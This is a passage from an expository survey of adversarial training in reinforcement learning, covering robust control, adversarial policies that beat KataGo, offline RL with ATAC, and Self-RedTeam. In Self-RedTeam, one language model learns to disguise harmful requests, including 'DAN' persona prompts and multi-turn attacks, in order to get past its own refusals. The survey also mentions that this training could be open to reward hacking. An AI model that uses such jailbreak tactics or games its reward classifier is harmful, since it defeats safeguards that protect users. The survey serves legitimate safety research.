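| 4 | −0.44, −1.50 | 1.56 | −0.20, −0.93 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −1.19, −1.28 | 1.75 | −0.67, −0.60 | 0.90 |
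| 6 | −1.83, −0.69 | 1.95 | −0.97, −0.11 | 0.97 |

While $x$ is positive, the adversary lowers $y$. Once $y$ is negative, the agent gains by lowering $x$, and once $x$ is negative too, the adversary gains by raising $y$ again. When both move at once, the squared distance from equilibrium after a step is

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

so every step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12, and the players spiral outward. A smaller $\eta$ slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. When the players take turns, they stay between 0.89 and 1.15 from the equilibrium forever, completing a lap about every 12 steps.

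Training each player for longer before switching to the other doesn't help. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1 and each player trains until it can't improve, their choices jump from corner to corner of the allowed square and the reward alternates between 1 and −1. The conveyor-belt robot and its adversary would cycle in the same way. When the robot uses a firm grip, the adversary sends fragile objects. The robot then switches to a gentle grip, the adversary switches to heavy objects, and the robot returns to the firm grip.

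Robot control differs from this game, and the policies that Pinto and colleagues trained clearly learned something useful. But Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that these updates can be unstable even in linear-quadratic systems, which are among the simplest that control engineers study. A high score against the current adversary is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the agent may have forgotten how to handle an earlier one.

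### Opponents that are too strong

Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary with enough force can always stop the agent from completing its task. An agent that scores zero whatever it does can't learn which of its actions are better. A slightly weaker adversary may make the agent overcautious. If another driver obstructs a car at every junction in training, waiting is often the best policy, so the car will also wait in ordinary traffic.

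Huang and colleagues observed the extreme case in a simulated highway merge, where the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. After about 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the main lane before the agent arrived. The agent's reward stayed at the lowest possible value for the rest of training, and it learned only to drive into the end of the ramp.

Their remedy changes what the adversary earns. Its objective becomes

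$$w\cdot(-R)+(1-w)\cdot V^*$$

where $R$ is the agent's expected return, $V^*$ is the highest return that any agent could get in the same situation, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. They estimate $V^*$ by training a third network, the oracle, in the environment that the adversary creates. The table works through three traffic situations with invented returns.

| | Agent's return | Best possible return | Adversary earns, $w=1$ | Adversary earns, $w=0.5$ | Adversary earns, $w=0$ |
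|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open lane** | 9 | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| **Tight gap** | 3 | 8 | −3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| **Blocked lane** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary blocks the lane when $w = 1$, which makes the game zero-sum, and leaves it open when $w = 0$. When $w = 0.5$, it picks the tight gap, where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. Once the agent masters tight gaps, the adversary has to find another situation that the oracle handles better than the agent does.

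Huang and colleagues also changed how the agent learns. They model training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. This resembles deployment, where developers fix the policy before the world tests it. Von Neumann's theorem makes the order of play irrelevant in a finite game with randomized strategies, but that result doesn't generally carry over to the weights of neural networks. The agent, as leader, therefore takes into account how the adversary will respond to a change in its policy. If $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights, $\psi$ for the adversary's and $f$ for the agent's expected return, the agent follows

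$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}$$

where $\psi^*$ is the adversary's best response to $\theta$. Ordinary training uses only the first term on the right.

In the $xy$ game, the extra term pulls the agent towards zero, because the adversary can do more damage the further $x$ is from zero. Computing the term requires a small stabilizing constant, which Huang and colleagues call $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent moves $x$ by $\eta(y - x)$ instead of $\eta y$. If the players start again from $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and move simultaneously, their distance from equilibrium after six steps is 0.42, compared with 1.95 before, and it continues to shrink towards zero.

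In the highway merge, the new agent learned to enter the middle lane and then move directly to the far lane, out of the other car's way. When Huang and colleagues varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10, the new agent's mean reward was well above that of the zero-sum agent and that of an agent trained without an adversary. That comparison changed both the adversary's objective and the agent's update. Huang and colleagues separated the two changes in a second task, landing a spacecraft whose engines respond late. With $w$ fixed at 0.5, the leader-follower update still gave steadier training than two versions of alternating updates.

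The weight $w$ has to be chosen carefully. In the landing task, agents trained with $w$ at 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, but those trained at 0.6 were overcautious. A rule that adjusts $w$ automatically did about as well as the best fixed values. Computation is a more serious limit because the extra term uses a matrix of second derivatives. For a network with 10,000 parameters, that matrix has 100 million entries, and large language models have billions of parameters. Huang and colleagues left faster approximations to future work.

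A newer method, RACER, uses a cheaper way to restrain the adversary. Jiaxi Wu, Tiantian Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestrained adversary keeps knocking a simulated walker into positions from which it can't recover, so the agent sees little normal walking. They changed the adversary's reward to

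$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\big(r+\textstyle\sum_i\beta_i\max(0,\epsilon_i-s_i)\big)$$

where each $s_i$ is a measurement such as the height of the torso, $\epsilon_i$ is the level below which it signals danger, and $\beta_i$ is a weight. For measurements that are dangerous when high, the subtraction is reversed. If the danger level for the torso is 1 metre and its weight is 2, a torso at 0.6 metres costs the adversary 0.8. The adversary can still earn reward by slowing the walker down, but it earns less by tipping it over.

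RACER also changes how the agent learns from its value estimators (the "critics" in the title). The underlying algorithm trains two estimators and uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimating value. Under an adversary's disturbances, the two predictions often differ widely. If they are 100 and 60, for example, the algorithm uses 60. Repeatedly using a much lower prediction distorts learning, so RACER penalizes large differences between the two.

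Jiaxi Wu and colleagues froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over five training runs. QARL is a 2024 method that makes the adversary's play more rational as training proceeds.

| Task | Pinto and colleagues' method | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walker, running** | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| **Hopper, standing** | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
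| **Half-cheetah, running** | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| **Pole on a cart** | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but results vary too much between runs for five runs to show that it is better. On the walker, its lead over the 2017 method is 42 points, with a standard error of about 31. Surprisingly, the 2017 method does about as well as QARL. Some evidence does favor RACER. Switching off either of its parts lowered performance in separate tests, and adding it to two other methods improved them.

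### Adversarial policies

Game-playing agents often learn by self-play, in which an agent's adversaries are copies of itself. Idealized versions provably converge to an equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the agent. One might therefore expect an agent that becomes very strong through self-play to be robust too.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another research group had trained the runner and the blocker against each other, with at least 680 million steps of simulation for each published pair. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker from scratch for 20 million steps. The new blocker could only move its own body, and couldn't see the runner's weights or alter the runner's observations.

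The original blocker won 47% of contests, and the adversary that replaced it won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the original blocker, which won 78% of contests, but it beat the adversary in 99%. So seeing the adversary's body was causing the runner to fall. Strange behavior alone doesn't explain the falls, since a blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of contests.

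The adversary did worse when it had less freedom. In a sumo contest, where a wrestler that falls loses at once, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This won 88% of contests against one wrestler, but only 62% and 45% against two others, lower rates than normal opponents achieved. It did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots, whose position takes fewer numbers to describe.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of that skill, and the normal blocker beat it 57% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. They won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the retraining seems to have fixed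 the runner's confusion without making it robust to new adversaries.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this kind of weakness is not confined to clumsy agents like these robots. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

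An adversary that starts with random weights almost never beats KataGo, so at first it has few or no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search, and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. In its own search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not read its weights.

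The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo running without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained another adversary. The new one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 96% of games against it at 4,096 search visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 72% of games at 10 million visits.

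Training these adversaries took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to amateurs, so Go players can't all be ranked in a single order of skill. Self-play had made KataGo strong against opponents that play like itself, which rarely set this kind of trap. Human experts later learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

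### Attempts to defend KataGo

Go should be a favorable setting for defense because the rules permit few moves, the program is far stronger than any human, and Wang's team had already identified the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defense. From December 2022, between 0.08% and a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way, with the share growing over time. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. The second defense alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and retraining KataGo against the adversary, which was the opponent in 18% of KataGo's training games. For the third, Tseng and colleagues replaced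 KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. They suspected that a convolutional network might be poor at judging long chains of stones because it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods.

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice positions, December 2023** | 65% | 4,096 |
| **More practice positions, May 2024** | 56% | 65,536 |
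| **Nine rounds of attack and defense** | 42% | 65,536 |
| **Transformer** | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses made attacks harder, but none stopped them. All four adversaries in the table used versions of the cyclic attack that differed in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find these versions about equally easy to counter. KataGo had seen many examples in training but apparently still hadn't learned the general idea of a threatened ring. The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the agent does gives it little incentive to explore such positions.

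One adversary exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 program at 512 visits, but was less effective against deeper search.

These results directly test whether an agent that is robust to one opponent is also robust to others. In the nine-round contest, the retrained program usually learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games, and it also beat the earlier ones. The next adversary still won 42% of games against the final program, so a developer looking only at the earlier scores would have wrongly concluded that the defense worked.

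Training one new adversary isn't a sufficient test. Tseng and colleagues trained one against the program that came out of the ninth and final round, starting from an early version of the original adversary. It won 81% of games when the program used 512 search visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round won ten times as often as the new one did at 4,096 visits, even though the program was using 16 times as many, so a tester who had only the new adversary's results might wrongly decide that deeper search made the program safe. In game theory terms, every adversary gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, and that bound can be far below the true value if the adversary's training gets stuck.

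To be defensible, a claim of robustness must therefore include how hard the testers tried to beat the agent. Tseng and colleagues propose the computation needed to train a winning adversary as one measure of robustness. By this measure, the nine-round program is still weak, since training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. That was still about 1,400 days on a single graphics processor, which would deter a casual attacker.

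They are also hopeful because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Generating attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining the program against them, so faster attack methods might allow training on enough kinds of attack to protect the program against the rest. Other possibilities are to train against a varied population of opponents, or to keep updating the program while attackers are learning to exploit it.

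### One language model as attacker and defender

An attacker beats a language model by finding a prompt that gets it to produce something harmful. Developers usually collect such prompts, retrain the model to refuse them, and wait for new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues replaced this cycle with a game in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles at once. They describe their method, Self-RedTeam, which dates from 2025, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026).

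Each round starts with a harmful or harmless request. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. As defender, it responds to the rewritten request. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes. A separate classifier then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gets reward for avoiding harmful responses, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite reward. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus for preserving the original intent, so it can't win by changing the subject.

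Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a safe and helpful answer. If the attacker's policy and the defender's policy $\pi_D^*$ form an equilibrium, then

$$r\big(y,\pi_D^*(y)\big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every prompt } y$$

which means that the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some prompt gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing at least as well as that, so the defender's expected reward is −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy alone, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

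The theorem depends on the players reaching an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee they will. In the $xy$ game, for example, gradient steps never reach the equilibrium. In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't protect against harmful answers that the model scores as safe.

The proof also treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose that the defender, faced with a prompt that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, gives an excellent answer nine times in ten and a harmful one the tenth time. Its average reward on that prompt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the defender's expected reward at equilibrium is 0.8 or less, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, so the equilibrium can hold even though one answer in ten to it would be harmful. For a defender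 that samples, the proof therefore guarantees only a non-negative average reward on each prompt, not a safe answer every time.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including one whose safety training had been removed, and evaluated them on 14 benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks use fixed prompts, and three use attack programs that adapt to the model under test. The table gives some results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. The middle column shows a version that trained only as defender, on fixed prompts. Both trained versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general ability.

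| | Original model | Defender only | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain harmful requests that succeeded (WildGuardTest)** | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| **Disguised harmful requests that succeeded (WildGuardTest)** | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| **Disguised harmful requests that succeeded (WildJailbreak)** | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| **Requests to adopt an unrestricted persona that succeeded (DAN)** | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
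| **Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered (WildJailbreak)** | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Training against an attacker that also learns helped most with disguised requests and slightly increased unnecessary refusals. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in successful attacks of up to 95%, is less impressive than it sounds because some of those attacks rarely succeeded to begin with. In Llama 3.1-8B, for instance, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell by about 95%, from 6.3% to 0.3%. That model also lost some general ability, and its score on an instruction-following test dropped from 24.7 to 21.4.

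The changing defender also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks relied on one tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in Self-RedTeam. Pinto and colleagues sought the same advantage by continually updating their adversary.

The classifier that set the reward during training also scored some of the benchmarks, so part of the gain could be reward hacking. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a model with a different classifier and scoring it with the original one, and most of the improvement remained. The three adaptive attacks, which other judges scored, also succeeded less often. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for an attack that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for one that uses automatic optimization.

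The remaining adaptive attack spreads over several turns of conversation, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 88% to 80%. In training, the attacker sent one prompt and the defender gave one answer, so the defender was never trained against multi-turn attacks. Even at an exact equilibrium of that game, the theorem would cover only attacks that the attacker could have made in it.

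## Assuming the worst about actions that the data do not cover

The agents described so far could fail in a simulator or a game, where failure wastes only computing time. A hospital can't let a half-trained agent experiment on patients, and no simulator predicts patients' responses well enough to replace them. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns only from records of past decisions and their results. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, list clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems among the method's possible uses. The recorded policy, which produced the data, may belong to doctors, drivers or older software.

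Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with the same illness. Doctors gave treatment A to 95 of them, and 57 recovered (60%). They gave treatment B to the other five, and four recovered (80%). B's true recovery rate is only 40%, but even at that rate, four or more of five patients will recover by luck about 9% of the time. An ordinary value estimator learns to match the records, so it predicts 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The agent then prescribes B to everyone, and only 40% recover. If the hospital had tried ten treatments like B on five patients each, the chance of four or more recoveries with at least one of them would be about 60%. An agent that picks the highest estimate therefore tends to pick an overestimate.

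If the agent could run new trials, it would prescribe B, see the poor results and correct its estimate. Offline it cannot, so the error remains. In longer tasks the error also spreads, because the estimator calculates the value of each step partly from its own estimates for the next.

The usual remedy is pessimism, in which offline algorithms lower their estimates of unfamiliar actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary training, where algorithms often raise those estimates to encourage the agent to try the actions. A pessimistic agent may therefore pass over an unfamiliar action that is actually good. For the two treatments, the agent only has to compare the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals. The interval runs from about 50% to 70% for A and from 28% to 99% for B, so the agent prescribes A. But as Jiang and Xie note, such intervals are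 hard to compute for a neural network.

### A value estimator that acts as the adversary

Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC) doesn't need confidence intervals. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the value estimator (the "critic" in the name) the adversary. Among the estimators that roughly fit the records, ATAC uses the one that makes the agent look worst compared with the recorded policy. The agent then tries to do well under that estimator. This is a leader-follower game with the agent as leader:

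$$\hat{\pi}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,f^{\pi})\quad\text{where}\quad f^{\pi}\in\arg\min_{f}\ \big[\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)\big]$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, measures relative pessimism:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the recorded policy, and $s$ and $a$ are a recorded state and action. The estimator's output $f(s,a)$ is the predicted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $f(s,\pi)$ is the average prediction for the actions that $\pi$ would choose in $s$. The term is negative when the estimator predicts a lower return for the agent's choices than for the recorded ones.

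The second term, $\mathcal{E}$, measures Bellman consistency, which means that the value of an action should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(f(s,a)-R(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s',\pi)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The weight $\beta$, which is zero or more, sets how much the adversary loses by departing from the records.

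The hospital example has one state and ends after one action, so the second term only compares the estimates with the recorded recovery rates. If $p$ is the probability that the agent prescribes B, the two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}=(p-0.05)(f_B-f_A),\qquad \mathcal{E}=0.95\,(f_A-0.6)^2+0.05\,(f_B-0.8)^2$$

B accounts for only 5% of the records, so the adversary's penalty for moving B's estimate is a nineteenth of the penalty for moving A's by the same amount. The table shows the adversary's estimates for four policies, with $\beta=10$ and all estimates limited to between 0 and 1.

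| Agent's policy | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Agent's score, $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same as recorded (B for 5%)** | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0 |
| **Always A** | 0.597 | 0.850 | −0.013 |
| **Always B** | 0.650 | 0.000 | −0.618 |
| **B for 14.5%** | 0.605 | 0.705 | 0.010 |

The last row shows the best the agent can do. Under the ordinary estimator, the agent prescribed B every time, but under the adversarial one it prescribes A to 85.5% of patients. If it had to choose one treatment for everyone, it would choose A. It would switch entirely to B if 50 of the 100 patients had received B and 40 of them had recovered. B's recorded recovery rate would still be 80%, but the adversary could no longer lower B's estimate so easily.

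The result also depends on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the adversary can ignore the records and make any departure from the recorded policy look bad, so the agent copies that policy exactly. When $\beta$ is 100 or more, the adversary has to stay so close to the recorded rates that the agent always prescribes B. The formula uses each treatment's share of the records, not the number of patients, so developers should raise $\beta$ as the number of records grows. In the main theorem of Cheng and colleagues, $\beta$ is proportional to $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of records, so $\beta$ would be about 22 times as large with 100 times as many records.

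### Why the learned policy should be no worse than the recorded one

Let $Q^\pi$ be the correct value function for the agent's policy. By a standard result, the performance difference lemma, its relative term gives the agent's true advantage over the recorded policy, multiplied by a positive constant:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^{\pi})=(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big)$$

The correct function is also perfectly consistent, so $\mathcal{E}(\pi,Q^\pi)=0$. The adversary could have chosen $Q^\pi$ but picked the estimator with the lowest total, so its total can't be higher than that of $Q^\pi$. Since $\beta\,\mathcal{E}$ is never negative,

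$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f^{\pi})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,f^{\pi})+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f^{\pi})\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big)$$

The agent's score therefore never overstates its true advantage. An agent that copies the recorded policy scores zero under every estimator, because it is being compared with itself. The agent picks the policy with the highest score, and copying is one of its options, so its final score, and therefore its true advantage, is at least zero. This argument does not depend on the size of $\beta$.

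Earlier methods used absolute pessimism, in which the adversary minimizes the agent's predicted return instead of its advantage over the recorded policy. If $\beta$ is zero, this adversary can assign every action the lowest possible value, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them. These methods improve on the recorded policy only when $\beta$ is well chosen.

The proof makes several assumptions. The estimators available to the adversary must include the correct value function for every policy that the agent might adopt. The agent must be able to represent the recorded policy, and training must find the best solution. The proof also treats the records as unlimited. For $N$ records, Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

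$$J(\mu)-J(\bar{\pi})\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+\frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\,d}{(1-\gamma)N}\right)+\varepsilon$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the learned policy, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $d$ measures how complex the policies and estimators are, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from imperfect training. The possible loss shrinks to the training error as the records accumulate, provided that $\beta$ grows more slowly than $N$.

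The hospital example shows the effect of the second term. The recorded policy cures 59% of patients. At $\beta=10$ the learned policy cures 57.1%, because the agent still gives some weight to B's four lucky recoveries. At $\beta=100$ it cures 40%. The claim "no worse over a range of $\beta$" therefore holds only up to a sampling error that grows with $\beta$.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, beyond matching the recorded policy, ATAC can compete with any policy whose states and actions the records cover well. This result requires a suitable $\beta$ and a further assumption about the estimators, and its sampling error shrinks more slowly, as $N^{-1/3}$.

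### Results on recorded robot data

Cheng and colleagues tested a neural network version of ATAC on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behavior from simulated robots, where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They compared ATAC with the published results of four leading methods. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data, COMBO does this with a learned model of the environment, TD3+BC penalizes the agent for departing from the recorded actions, and IQL avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. The table shows scores for six of the 24 datasets. ATAC's scores are medians over ten training runs, and a dash means there was no published result.

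| Robot and source of the data | Recorded policy | ATAC | CQL | COMBO | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Walker, training history of a mediocre policy** | 14.8 | 92.5 | 32.6 | 56.0 | 25.2 | 73.9 |
| **Hopper, mediocre policy** | 44.2 | 85.6 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 99.5 | 66.3 |
| **Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies** | 64.3 | 94.8 | 62.4 | 90.0 | 97.9 | 86.7 |
| **Half-cheetah, random policy** | −0.1 | 3.9 | 35.4 | 38.8 | 10.2 | – |
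| **Robot hand with hammer, expert policy** | 96.3 | 126.9 | 86.7 | – | – | – |
| **Robot hand with pen, human operators** | 207.8 | 53.1 | 37.5 | – | – | 71.5 |

ATAC improved on the recorded policy in all 12 walking and running datasets. Its lead over the four other methods depends on which version of the policy is reported. The final version beat all four on 4 of the 12 datasets. The best of nine versions saved during training beat them all on 9, but finding it requires running all nine in the simulator. Cheng and colleagues also chose $\beta$ for each dataset this way, so their results relied on some new trials in the simulator.

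The relative comparison itself clearly helped. Switching the same program to absolute pessimism lowered its score on the half-cheetah's mixed data from 94.8 to 39.7. On one set of hopper data, ATAC beat the recorded policy for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism beat it only in a narrow range.

The method failed on all eight robot-hand datasets that came from human operators or from imitations of them, and no other method matched the recorded policy on those datasets either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people act partly on what happened earlier. If so, a policy that depends only on the current state can't reproduce their behavior, and the assumption that the agent can copy the recorded policy is false. Plain imitation also did badly, which fits this explanation. It scored 34.4 on the human pen data.

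Individual policies from training were much less reliable than the theorem might suggest. Cheng and colleagues measured them at many points in training and for every $\beta$ they tried, including poor choices. With the expert hammer data, the median policy scored 60% below the recorded one. With the walker's training history, at least 30% of the policies scored about zero. The theorem covers a random mixture of all the policies produced in training, whereas the program returns a single one. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta$ at zero and raising it until performance drops, but in a hospital that drop would mean worse outcomes for patients.

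### Later corrections and extensions

Jiang and Xie, who also helped develop ATAC, identify a deeper gap between the theory and the program. In the theory, the adversary adjusts its estimates for all time steps together to make the agent's overall result look bad, whereas the program, like most neural network methods, fits each estimate to its own estimate for the next step. The later estimates are then largely settled before the earlier ones, so pessimism about the whole episode barely affects the later estimates. This breaks the guarantee, so the benchmark scores support the program without confirming the theorem.

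A second problem, which Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026) note in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, is that earlier proofs for practical algorithms assume the agent updates its policy separately in every state. A neural network can't do this because its weights affect many states at once. Suppose raising one weight makes a treatment more likely for both mild and severe cases, and the treatment helps the mild cases but harms the severe ones. Whether to raise the weight depends on how common each kind of case is. A better policy might change that mix by preventing severe cases, but the records show only the mix under the old policy.

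Li and colleagues prove that, because of this, a broad class of updates can fall short of a better policy by a fixed amount in every round, even with unlimited data and exact value estimates. This problem arguably affects the comparison with the recorded policy less, since the records show how often that policy visits each state.

They propose two repairs. The first fits the change in the policy to the estimated benefit of each action by least squares. Squared errors can't cancel between states, so a small error on the records limits the error for any policy that the records cover well. The second guards against the worst reweighting of the records within a set limit. If the policy network can't represent the changes implied by the value estimates, both repairs leave an error that more data can't remove. When the records come from the same policy the agent is trying to match, the second repair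 becomes a form of imitation, much like ATAC with $\beta=0$. In a small simulated test of that case, it came close to the target policy's performance, while the least-squares version leveled off below it. The proofs cover policies with explicit action probabilities, but not deterministic or diffusion policies, which are common in robotics.

Other work keeps the relative comparison but changes the adversary. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and Boots (2023) use a learned model of the environment as the adversary. Their method, ARMOR, compares the agent with any reference policy the developers choose, and they prove that the agent does no worse than that policy even if the records don't cover it. As with ATAC, this holds because an agent that copies the reference policy ties with it in every possible model. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline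 Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to human comparisons of the kind used in RLHF. Its adversary is a reward model that minimizes the agent's advantage over the recorded policy while staying close to what the comparisons imply.

### Harm that the records do not show

ATAC's adversary can lower an estimate only where the records leave it uncertain. Suppose treatment A damages the kidneys years later, but the hospital records only whether patients recovered within a month. The 95 records of A would still keep its estimate near 0.6, and with more records the adversary could lower it even less. The adversary treats the recorded reward as correct, so it can't detect an action that is harmful but scores well.

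The guarantee is also only as good as the recorded policy. If the recorded drivers crashed once in 10,000 trips, an agent that did the same would satisfy it. Because the guarantee concerns average return, an agent could crash more often and still satisfy it if it gained enough reward elsewhere, for instance by arriving sooner.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) address this trade-off in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, WSAC, records harm as a separate cost and adds a second adversarial estimator, which makes the agent's cost look as high as the records allow. The agent loses score, with weight $\lambda$, whenever this cost exceeds that of the recorded policy. With unlimited data and a correct set of estimators, they prove that the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the recorded one and that

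$$\max\big(0,J_c(\hat{\pi})\big)\ \le\ \max\big(0,J_c(\mu)\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

where $J_c$ is the expected cost, with zero as the safety limit. A large $\lambda$ makes the last term negligible, but if the recorded policy exceeds the limit by 0.3, the learned policy may do so too.

WSAC was the only one of seven methods to stay within the safety limit on all four simulated tasks. Its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.52 for the highest-scoring method, which exceeded the limit on three tasks. Unlike some earlier safe methods, WSAC doesn't need records of every policy the agent might try. Wei and colleagues consider that requirement impossible to meet in safety-critical work, because someone would have to take the dangerous actions to record them.

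## Critics that name a fault which a separate check confirms

Some critics can name a specific fault, such as a wrong birthplace in a biography, and a separate checker then tests whether the fault is real. ATAC's adversary can lower its estimate of a treatment but can't identify what is wrong with it.

In *RLAC*, Mian Wu, Gavin Zhang and colleagues (2026) count about 30 separate factual claims in an average eight-sentence biography, and an exhaustive checker has to look up each one. A program can receive infinitely many inputs, so no set of tests covers them all. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC), first released in November 2025, checks only the faults that a critic picks out.

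Checking every claim can also distort the score. A program that splits one sentence about the singer Aaron Kwok into claims may list "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer", so an average over claims counts nearly the same fact three times.

### From "all requirements met" to a minimax objective

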